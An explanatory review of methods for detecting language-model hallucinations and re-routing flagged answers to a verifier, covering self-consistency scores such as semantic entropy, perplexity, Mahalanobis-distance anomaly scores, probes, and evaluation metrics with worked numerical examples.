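# Hallucination detection by flagging unusual responses and re-routing them for verification

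## What does it mean to flag an answer and send it for verification?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from those its training makes likely at that point. This procedure doesn't check the text against the facts, and models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as content that reads well but is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

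Hallucination detection means finding hallucinations after the model has written them. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) distinguish it from prevention, which changes the data or training so that fewer errors arise, and from mitigation, which limits the damage once an error exists. A system that flags suspect answers and re-routes them to a second model combines detection with mitigation, because it tries to catch likely errors and repair or stop them before a user relies on them.

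### Two kinds of hallucination

A factuality hallucination conflicts with facts about the world. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the instructions or source the user supplied. In their example of this, a passage describes how plastic pollution harms marine life and ocean ecosystems. When asked for the harms, the model answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, which may well be true but is not in the passage.

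Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that either failure can occur without the other. A model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* might add that the author finished the manuscript in 1797, which may be true even if the source doesn't mention it. A model that accurately summarises a mistaken report produces a sentence that is supported but false. A checker that has only the report will pass that sentence, so the system's builders have to decide at the outset which evidence counts.

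Even when the evidence is fixed, people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used 2,526 bibliography entries to test programs that look for invented references. The top-ranked program depended on whether a real paper cited with the wrong details was counted as a hallucination.

Confabulations are a narrower class of hallucination that matters a good deal for detection. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define them as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This definition excludes common misconceptions that a model has absorbed and repeats every time.

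### One question through the pipeline

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate confabulation with the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on KRAS G12C, a mutated protein. Given the same instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation of the same protein. Suppose a user asks this question and the target model, the one whose answers the system checks, replies G12D.

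A detector now gives the reply a score. One simple detector asks the target model the same question ten more times, out of the user's sight, and counts how many of the new answers disagree with the original. If six name G12C instead, the deviation score is 0.6. The system flags the reply because 0.6 is above the threshold its operator has chosen, say 0.3. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe converting a graded score into a yes-or-no decision in this way as the usual practice.

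A flagged reply can still be correct. If the target model had happened to reply G12C, the correct answer, four of the ten further answers would have disagreed, and the system would have flagged the reply with a score of 0.4.

The flagged reply goes to a verifier, typically another language model, perhaps with access to a search tool or the drug's official label. If the verifier confirms the reply, the system releases it. If it finds G12C on the label, the system can send the user a corrected answer. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system can withhold the reply or pass it to a person. Farquhar and colleagues also mention warning the user and giving the target model search results to work from. For citation checking, Kim and colleagues want a person to review every flag, because each flag amounts to an accusation against a named author.

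Working systems differ in what they re-route. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, audited all 2,989 answers with Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations. Lynx caught almost all the hallucinations, but only 36% to 57% of its flags were right, depending on the test condition, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 then re-read every flagged answer and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations. In Kim and colleagues' pipeline, a rule-based program sorts references into verified, hallucinated and uncertain, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model.

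In either design, the verifier never receives an answer that the first stage has cleared. If a detector flags 80 out of 100 hallucinations and the verifier catches 90% of those, the pipeline stops 72, and even a perfect verifier would stop only 80.

### Why flag first?

The main objections to verifying every answer instead are cost and delay. Suppose scoring an answer costs *d*, verifying one costs *v*, and the system flags a fraction *f* of answers. Verifying everything costs *v* per answer, while flagging first costs *d* + *fv*, so flagging is cheaper whenever *d* is less than (1 − *f*)*v*. At a flag rate of 10%, flagging saves money if scoring an answer costs less than 90% as much as verifying it.

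Verifying only flagged answers often takes far less computation than verifying every answer. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a score that an ordinary processor can compute from a reference table of word ranks. On one benchmark, sending 10% of inputs to a detector that needs much more computation, and using this score for the rest, kept most of that detector's accuracy. Many queries need no factual check at all. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes software that directs queries among models, puts the share of non-factual queries, such as creative writing, at 40–60%.

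Verification gets expensive when the verifier has to find its own evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models questions about a folder of financial documents where the useful files were mixed in with irrelevant ones. The models made between 16 and 26 tool calls per question on average, and each correct answer cost between $0.37 and $1.20. A verifier working from the same folder would have to do much the same searching.

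Some detectors, however, require a lot of computation. One that draws ten extra answers has to run the model ten more times. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, found that methods relying on repeated generation consistently required more computation than those that reuse a single answer.

Another reason to be selective is that verifiers also reject correct answers. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up every reference in bibliographic databases, it wrongly flagged 48% of the valid ones. It tended to treat one missing database record as proof that a reference was made up. When the rule-based program settled the clear cases first, the figure fell to about 4%. Kim and colleagues regard that as a best case because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

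### Why not ask the model how sure it is?

A system can ask a model how confident it is in each answer, which takes little extra computation, but many models report high confidence whether they are right or wrong. Sánchez asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 with every answer. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers at 90 or above, with a mean of 98.5, and 83% of them were right. The uniformity is a bigger problem than the overstatement, because subtracting 15 points would correct the overstatement, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when both receive nearly the same number.

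Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. When it stated a confidence of 90 or more, its mean confidence was 94.5 and its accuracy was 94.8%. But the test had only 41 distinct questions, and its automatic grader could mark "$8.4M" wrong where the answer key had "$8.4 million", so the exact gaps are not very reliable.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a mechanism for why a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct, at least in small open models. Researchers replaced a model's wrong answer with other answers, including the correct one, and measured how its stated confidence changed. The internal circuit that produced the confidence depended on which answer the model had committed to, and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct.

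A model's stated confidence is an erratic detector of wrong answers. In tests by Kang and colleagues, it separated GPT-4o-mini's right and wrong trivia answers slightly better than any other method that needed no training labels. With the same model on school mathematics problems, it ranked last of twelve methods.

### What counts as unusual

Most other detectors compare an answer with an expected pattern, which can come from three places.

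In the sotorasib example, the expected pattern came from the target model's repeated answers to the same question. If the model keeps giving the same answer in different words, the detector treats that answer as normal, and it treats answers that differ in meaning as a warning sign.

A detector can also use a reference distribution, a statistical description of normal text or of normal activity inside the model. Kang and colleagues describe a method that records the model's internal states on training examples, summarises them by their average and spread, and measures how far the state for a new input lies from that distribution. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* does something similar with its table of word ranks. A module of *SelfCheck-Eval* combines a reference distribution with repeated answers. It counts words across the answers, then treats an answer as suspect if its words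 are improbable under those counts.

The remaining source is a boundary learned from labelled answers. Someone marks each answer in a set as correct or hallucinated, then trains a small classifier to tell the two apart. A classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input is called a probe.

All of these detectors rely on wrong answers looking measurably different from correct ones. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out that methods based on surprise or uncertainty can miss errors because a model can produce a statistically confident continuation that is invalid. For example, a model repeats a widespread misconception consistently and in ordinary words. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not claim to catch systematic errors. A classifier trained on labels has a better chance of catching them, because the labels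 can mark a common misconception as false, but it relies on future errors resembling those in its training set. Farquhar and colleagues found that such a classifier performed worse when the questions came from a different dataset.

### What a detector can read

The choice of detector also depends on how much of the target model can be inspected. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

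| Access | What the detector reads | Typical detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Only the text of one or more answers | Stated confidence; agreement among repeated answers |
| Grey-box | Token probabilities, usually alongside the text | Average token probability; spread of probability over sampled answers |
| White-box | Hidden states, attention patterns and other internal activations | Distance from normal states; probes |

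Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* that companies do not give outsiders access to the hidden states of frontier models, so white-box detectors can be used only on open-weight models or by the companies that run the closed ones. Probabilities may also be unavailable. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, its interface did not expose them, so the researchers estimated the probability of each meaning from how often it appeared among the sampled answers. Repeated sampling can thus make up for limited access, but it requires more computation. More access does not guarantee a better detector, since Li and colleagues found that some grey-box methods outperformed some white-box ones.

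### How to measure a detector

Suppose a target model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are hallucinations. The base rate, the share of all answers that are hallucinations, is 10%. A detector flags 80 of the hallucinations and 90 of the 900 correct answers. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of correct answers it wrongly flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, is 80 out of 170, or 47%.

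Now let the target model improve until only 20 of its 1,000 answers are hallucinations, and keep the detector's recall and false positive rate as they were. It flags 16 hallucinations and 98 correct answers, and precision drops to 14%. The general relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that recall and the false positive rate carry over from one setting to another, but precision does not. In the HALLMARK tests, for example, GPT-5.1 working without lookups had a recall of 83.7% and a false positive rate of 41.1%. More than half of the test entries were hallucinated, so about 71% of its flags were right. If only 2% were hallucinated, which Kim and colleagues take as a realistic rate for conference submissions, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision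 of about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every hallucinated entry caught.

However, the false positive rate carries over only while the correct answers remain of the same kind. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on a set that included papers from after its training data ended.

Recall, precision and the false positive rate all depend on where the operator sets the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a hallucination with a correct answer. The hallucination scores higher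 in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, an operator can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at a given threshold and base rate.

Rejection accuracy is closer to what a user would notice. Farquhar and colleagues define it as the model's accuracy on the answers that remain after the system refuses the most suspect ones. In the five-answer example, the model starts with three of its five answers correct, or 60%. Refusing the answer that scored 0.9 leaves three correct out of four, or 75%. Also refusing the next most suspect answer, which scored 0.5, removes a correct answer and lowers accuracy to two out of three, or 67%. Farquhar and colleagues summarise the results over all cut-offs in a single figure, AURAC, which also rises when the target model itself is more accurate.

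All of these measures require correctly labelled answers and a decision about what unit to label. A benchmark may label whole answers, separate claims, or the exact words that are wrong. Belikova and Rykov scored the same prediction against character, word, entity and sentence annotations, using the usual metric for each, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

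## What does disagreement among repeated answers reveal?

A language model that has learned the answer to a question usually gives that answer every time, while one that hasn't gives plausible answers whose content tends to change from one attempt to the next. Self-consistency detectors, like the one in the sotorasib example, rely on this difference.

Disagreement among repeated answers comes from the probabilities a model assigns to each word. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer", because Messi appears so often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", no profession is much more probable than the others, so repeated samples give different ones. Farquhar and colleagues show the same contrast in answers from Meta's open model Llama 2. When asked which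 country has fado as its national music, the model named Portugal each time. Its answers about the function of the stard10 protein, which transports lipids, ranged from cell movement to genetic recombination.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers per question from OPT-30B, an older open model, and counted the distinct meanings. On trivia questions, the answers had 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The gap was smaller when the model could read a passage containing the answer, with 1.3 meanings when it was right and 1.8 when it was wrong. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) found support for the general idea that answers vary more when the model is wrong, on eight datasets covering question answering, summarisation and database queries.

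### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT was an early detector of this kind, and it needs only the model's text. The target model first answers the prompt at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most probable tokens. It then answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1, which lets it choose less probable tokens too. Without that randomness, the answers would be nearly identical and their agreement would mean little.

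The detector then takes each sentence of the original answer and compares it with each of the 20 samples. One version uses an entailment model, a small model that judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ P(sample *n* contradicts the sentence),

where *N* is the number of samples. The calculation leaves out the "neither" option, so the score depends only on the balance between contradiction and support. Another version asks a large language model whether each sample supports the sentence. It counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, then takes the average.

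Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores 73, the percentage of sentences with errors. The entailment version scored 92.5 and the version that questions a language model scored 93.4, while the best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5.

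A harder test was to find wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Random guessing scored 30 and the best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 53. The score rose to 65 when the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so the samples had provided much, but not all, of the benefit of a reference text.

### From wording to meaning

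SelfCheckGPT compares one answer with the others. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures how widely the whole set of answers is spread. Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty over a set of possibilities with probabilities *p*:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

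A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, but the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94 nats. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome", although the model would then be far less certain about the capital. Adding the probabilities of the two answers that mean Paris gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, which lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

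The detector groups answers by meaning, putting two together only if each entails the other. It attaches the question to both answers first, because "Paris" alone entails nothing about France. It compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, since all members of a group should mean the same thing, and starts a new group if none match. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the entailment model's judgements by hand and found that 93% were correct for trivia answers and 96% for answers based on a passage.

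The detector then estimates a probability for each group. If the target model's token probabilities are available, the detector adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group. Otherwise, it uses the group's share of the samples. Farquhar and colleagues found that this variant, called discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well.

The grouping can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the detector put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

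In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments with OPT-30B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions. Counting the distinct meanings did nearly as well, at 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues later tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and open models from 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wording. In these tests, every wrong answer counted as something to detect, including consistent errors, which the method isn't designed to find.

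### A worked example

Suppose a system asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats.

Raising *e* to this power gives about 2.2, so the answers are as spread out as they would be across that many equally common meanings.

If all ten answers were worded differently, entropy over wording would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It would also be 2.30 nats if all ten meant Canberra and differed only in phrasing. A detector that used wording would give both cases the same score, while semantic entropy is 0.80 nats in the first case and 0 in the second.

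Mean pairwise distance is a simpler score. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compute it by building a table that compares every sampled answer with every answer, including itself, then subtracting the average entailment from one. With ten answers, the table has 100 entries. If each entry is either 0 or 1, the seven Canberra answers contribute 7 × 7 = 49 ones, the two Sydney answers 2 × 2 = 4, and the single Melbourne answer 1. The mean pairwise distance is therefore 1 − 54/100 = 0.46. In practice, the entailment model gives values between 0 and 1, so partial matches count partially and the detector doesn't have to sort answers into groups.

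| Sizes of the meaning groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The two scores can rank questions differently. Semantic entropy ranks the 7-2-1 split as more suspicious than an even split between two answers, because it gives more weight to rare extra meanings. Mean pairwise distance ranks the even split higher, because two answers picked at random are more likely to disagree. The choice of formula may matter less than it seems, since Xue and colleagues found that the best ones already come close to the limit of what agreement among one model's answers can reveal.

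Both scores describe the question rather than the particular answer the user would see. In the example, the scores would be 0.80 and 0.46 whether the system's original reply was Canberra or Melbourne. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) recommends comparing the samples with the reply itself, as in the sotorasib example, to judge that reply. By that measure, 30% of the samples disagree with Canberra and 90% with Melbourne.

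### What the extra answers cost

These detectors use nearly all their computation to generate the extra answers rather than to compare them. Kuhn and colleagues note that their entailment model compares a pair of answers faster than the main model generates a single token. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Drawing fewer samples takes less compute but makes disagreement easier to miss. If a model would give a different answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten samples all agree and a 59% chance that five do. In one of Manakul and colleagues' tests, cutting the number of samples from 20 to four only lowered the correlation between the scores and human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.76.

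*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) varies the number of samples from question to question. After each sample, the method updates its estimate of the semantic entropy and the uncertainty of that estimate, and it stops once the uncertainty is small enough. It also uses the probability of each sampled answer. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings can share at most 0.05, so the entropy must be low and further samples would add little. The method matched the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy with 59% of the samples, but it works only where token probabilities are available.

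Some samples are also wasted because they duplicate one another. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* proposes replacing random sampling with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers in parallel and so produces distinct answers.

Other refinements use the model's internal states. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, still draw ten answers but do not use the entailment model. They take the model's internal state at the end of each answer and calculate how many different directions those states effectively point in. On three small open models, the method's average AUROC was less than 0.01 higher than that of semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probes, which *ShED-HD* (2025) describes, predict from the internal states of a single answer whether the semantic entropy would be high, so they need no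 extra answers once trained.

### Long answers

A biography or a report contains many claims, and two good versions may cover different ones. If one biography describes the subject's family and another describes their career, neither entails the other, so a detector that compares whole answers would count them as a disagreement even if every sentence in both were true.

Farquhar and colleagues tackled this with biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, without having to follow the original biography's order or choice of topics. The researchers computed semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim, then averaged it across each claim's questions. These scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking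 GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

This requires generating a lot of text. An answer with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 more short answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) tested versions with five questions per claim, which would mean 100 questions for the same answer.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of claim-by-claim detectors, and the simplest matched or beat the more complex ones, including those that generate questions and those that build a network of claims and answers. The simplest method samples the whole long answer several times, splits only the original into claims, and scores each claim by how strongly the sampled answers entail it on average. It uses the same samples for every claim.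 Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which can mix true and false statements. Using the scores to filter out doubtful claims made the remaining text considerably more accurate.

The simple method, which scores a claim by the share of samples that repeat it, can count omissions as disagreement. Suppose a biography correctly gives someone's birthplace, and three of ten samples repeat it while the other seven leave it out. The claim scores about 0.3, the same as if those seven had contradicted it. Counting only contradictions would avoid flagging the claim, but it would also miss an invented detail that no other sample mentioned.

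*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) sorts 25 samples by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of that three-way split. The entropy rises when the samples are divided, but it is zero both when all 25 support the claim and when all 25 contradict it. A system that uses this score would also need to check whether the samples tend to support or contradict the claim.

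A false statement early in a long answer can also lead to several more that are consistent with it, because the model writes each sentence based on what it has already written. *IUQ* (2026) therefore starts with the share of samples that entail a claim and adjusts that share for unfaithful claims earlier in the same answer.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, so a detector can compare both the steps and the final answers across attempts. The answers can agree even when the steps behind them differ. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a small reasoning model that answered "New York City" in three of four attempts at a question but reached it by different routes, several of which included invented facts. A detector that compared only the answers would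 have rated them fairly consistent.

Comparing the steps creates the opposite problem, because two sound arguments for the same conclusion may share almost no steps. RACE, a detector proposed by Wang and colleagues, partly addresses this by looking for contradictions rather than differences. A small model first reduces each chain to the steps that lead to the answer, leaving out abandoned ideas. An entailment model then estimates how far the sampled chains contradict each step of the original, giving more weight to the steps that matter most to the answer. RACE adds three other measures: how much the final answers vary, how well the original reasoning predicts the sampled answers, and how much of the original chain the small model removed. Overall, the combined score did better than detectors that used only the answers, on both reasoning models and ordinary ones.

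For some models, the entropy of the final answer is a misleading signal of hallucination. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models that reason about images before answering. The entropy of the final answer had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that hallucinated answers tended to look more certain than correct ones. The entropy of the reasoning reached 0.79, and the length of the reasoning alone reached 0.78. One possible explanation is that the model resolves its uncertainty, rightly or wrongly, during the reasoning, before it writes its answer.

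### How consistent are current models?

Most of the experiments above used models that are now old or small. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the strongest current models. It gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and ran each task six times. The study measured reliability rather than hallucination detection, but its results show how often right and wrong answers persist when a model tries again.

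OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and had a 97.5% chance of being right on all four of four attempts. A correct answer was therefore almost always followed by more correct answers, which should keep false alarms low. But its chance of being right at least once in four attempts was only 97.9%, so when Astra got a task wrong, it also failed the next three attempts about 95% of the time.

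Not all strong models behave this way. GPT-6.2 Sol was nearly as accurate, at 97.3%, but the same calculation gives only about 59% for it, and about 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least accurate of the 18 models. Flash-Lite's correct answers were also less stable. Only 77% of them were followed by three more correct attempts, so a self-consistency detector would probably raise more false alarms on it.

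These figures put an upper limit on how many errors a detector would miss by comparing repeated answers, because Kelly and colleagues recorded only whether each attempt was right. A model that counts five mugs, then seven, then eight has failed three times, but its answers disagree and a detector could flag them. The rates also may not carry over to factual questions, because the researchers chose tasks that at least one leading model had already failed, and more than half involve images.

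The study also included close variants of each task, with, for example, different names or a different layout. When one of the 12 most reliable models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three on all six attempts. Small changes to a question may therefore expose errors that repeating the same question would miss. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending semantic entropy to rephrased questions for a similar purpose. A detector would have to use rewordings that keep the correct answer the same, but some of the variants in Kelly and colleagues' study change it.

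## Can distance from normal text or normal model states reveal a hallucination?

Anomaly detection compares a single answer with a fixed standard of what is normal, much as a bank compares a card payment with a customer's usual spending. It therefore doesn't need the repeated answers that some other detectors generate and compare.

### Perplexity

The simplest measure of how unusual an answer is uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. Perplexity averages the model's surprise over the whole answer:

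perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(token *t* | prompt and earlier tokens)),

where *T* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 5 means that it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step.

Suppose a model writes a four-token answer and gives three of the tokens a probability of 0.9, but the fourth, a doubtful name, only 0.1. The perplexity is 1.92, compared with 1.11 if all four tokens had a probability of 0.9. If the doubtful name appears in a 20-token answer whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is only 1.24, because perplexity averages over every token. Perplexity also rises when the model's probability is spread over several wordings of the same fact, a problem that semantic entropy was meant to solve.

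### Distance from familiar text

Perplexity can also be low when a model is working on material unlike its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles, then gave it articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. When they used perplexity to distinguish summaries of these unfamiliar articles from summaries of BBC articles, the AUROC was 0.424. This is worse than guessing, because the model tended to be slightly more confident on the unfamiliar articles. Some of its summaries of those articles were useless, including a common one that read, in full, "All images are copyrighted".

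The researchers' alternative uses the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, or vectors. They averaged the final-layer states over all the tokens of a text to get one vector for each article and another for each summary. They then fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the vectors from 10,000 BBC training examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new vector *x* lies from the centre of that curve:

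MD(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average vector, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training vectors vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. In one dimension, the formula gives the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. A vector two units from the average scores 4 along a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 along a direction where it is 4.

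Some texts are far from the average of any collection. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues fitted a second Gaussian to a broad sample of web pages and subtracted the distance to it:

relative distance = MD(to the BBC examples) − MD(to the general background).

A negative result means that the text resembles BBC material more than general web text. For summaries, the background came from the model's own summaries of web pages. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.944 and the relative distance 0.958. Both distances need almost no computation beyond running the model.

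### Unfamiliar is not the same as false

The AUROC of 0.958 measures how well the distance separated CNN articles, which were the cases to detect, from BBC articles. It does not measure how well the distance detected invented details in the summaries.

Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5, based on how informative, faithful and fluent they were. Within the BBC articles, the relative distance had a rank correlation of only 0.053 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, compared with 0.256 for perplexity. Across all four sources, the relative distance did better than perplexity, at 0.385 against 0.300. The model did worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, with an average rating of about 3.5 for BBC articles and 1.9 for chat conversations, so a score that varied with the kind of text also predicted quality.

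The same pattern appeared in translation. Legal documents scored as more familiar on relative distance than the translation model's own test data, and the model translated them better than any other material in the study.

Distance is therefore more useful for judging whether a model is suited to a request than for judging a particular answer. A distance score based only on the input is available before the model writes anything, so a system could send an unfamiliar request straight to another model. Distance also complements perplexity. When Ren and colleagues ranked the summaries by distance and by perplexity and added the two percentile ranks, the correlation with human ratings across all sources rose to 0.415.

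On factual questions, a detector that measures familiarity can miss false statements and flag true ones. The statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia is false, but it concerns a familiar subject and uses ordinary words. A correct description of the stard10 protein concerns a subject that rarely appears in a model's training data, so the detector would be more likely to flag it than the false statement about Sydney.

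In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested these distances on labelled hallucinations. They compared 46 scores on three small open models and four tasks, such as answering short factual questions and staying faithful to a source. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 model-task combinations. The probability of the whole answer, which is closely related to perplexity, was among the best scores on average, though its rank varied a lot across combinations.

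Agnimo and colleagues suggest that the distances fail because the same model produces both hallucinated and correct answers, so the internal states behind a hallucination may not be unusual. They also say the results may depend on which layer and reference data a researcher chooses. The three models date from 2023, so the exact ranking may not hold for newer ones, but the explanation would apply to any model.

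### Other reference points

Several later methods still use distance but measure it from a different reference. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token and then averages the distances, because the average state of a whole answer may carry little information about whether the answer is true. It also uses a correctness criterion to select the tokens that define normality, which brings "normal" closer to "correct". A general-purpose model's full training data would be an impractical reference because it is enormous and usually secret.

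When the model answers from a supplied document, the prompt can be the reference. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares the model's internal states for the prompt's tokens with those for the answer's tokens. It measures the difference using maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two sets of points differ, and treats a larger difference as a sign of hallucination. The prompt is a better reference than a general one for detecting faithfulness hallucinations. The method still needs training examples to choose which parts of the model to read.

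*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) trains a density model on pairs of factual and hallucinated states. The model learns to assign high probability to factual states and low probability to hallucinated ones, and new states with low probability are flagged. Hallucinated states score low partly because the model was trained to score them that way, so the method has much in common with probes.

*D-Score* (2026) estimates how many dimensions a model's sequence of internal states effectively occupies during a single pass over a text, without using reference data or labels. The idea is that when a model processes a claim that conflicts with what it has learned, its states may have to represent both the claim and some sign that it is doubtful. The method targets unsupported claims that the model internally treats as unlikely to be true, so it does not cover falsehoods the model has learned as fact.

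### Distance from the decision boundary

An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a picture of a horse "cat" or "dog". Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, compare this with a language model that answers a question without having the information to answer it. They treat next-token prediction as classification, with each token in the model's vocabulary as a class, and adapt two existing scores for image classifiers.

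Just before it chooses a token, the model has a final internal state *z*. Each token *v* in the vocabulary has its own weight vector *w*ᵥ and, in some models, a constant *b*ᵥ. The token's score, or logit, is *w*ᵥ·*z* + *b*ᵥ. The token with the highest logit is the model's first choice, *ĉ*.

The score NCI (short for "neural collapse-inspired") measures how closely the state points towards the first choice's weight vector:

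NCI = cos(*w*_ĉ, *z* − *μ*) × ‖*w*_ĉ‖,

where *μ* is the average state during training and the double bars denote a vector's length. Outsiders can't calculate that average for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. In a model without the constants *b*ᵥ, this point is zero, and NCI reduces to the first choice's logit divided by the length of *z*.

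The other score, fDBD ("fast decision boundary based detector"), measures how far the state would have to move before a different token became the first choice. For a rival token *c*, the distance is at least

*D*(*z*, *c*) = |(*w*_ĉ − *w*_c)·*z* + (*b*_ĉ − *b*_c)| / ‖*w*_ĉ − *w*_c‖.

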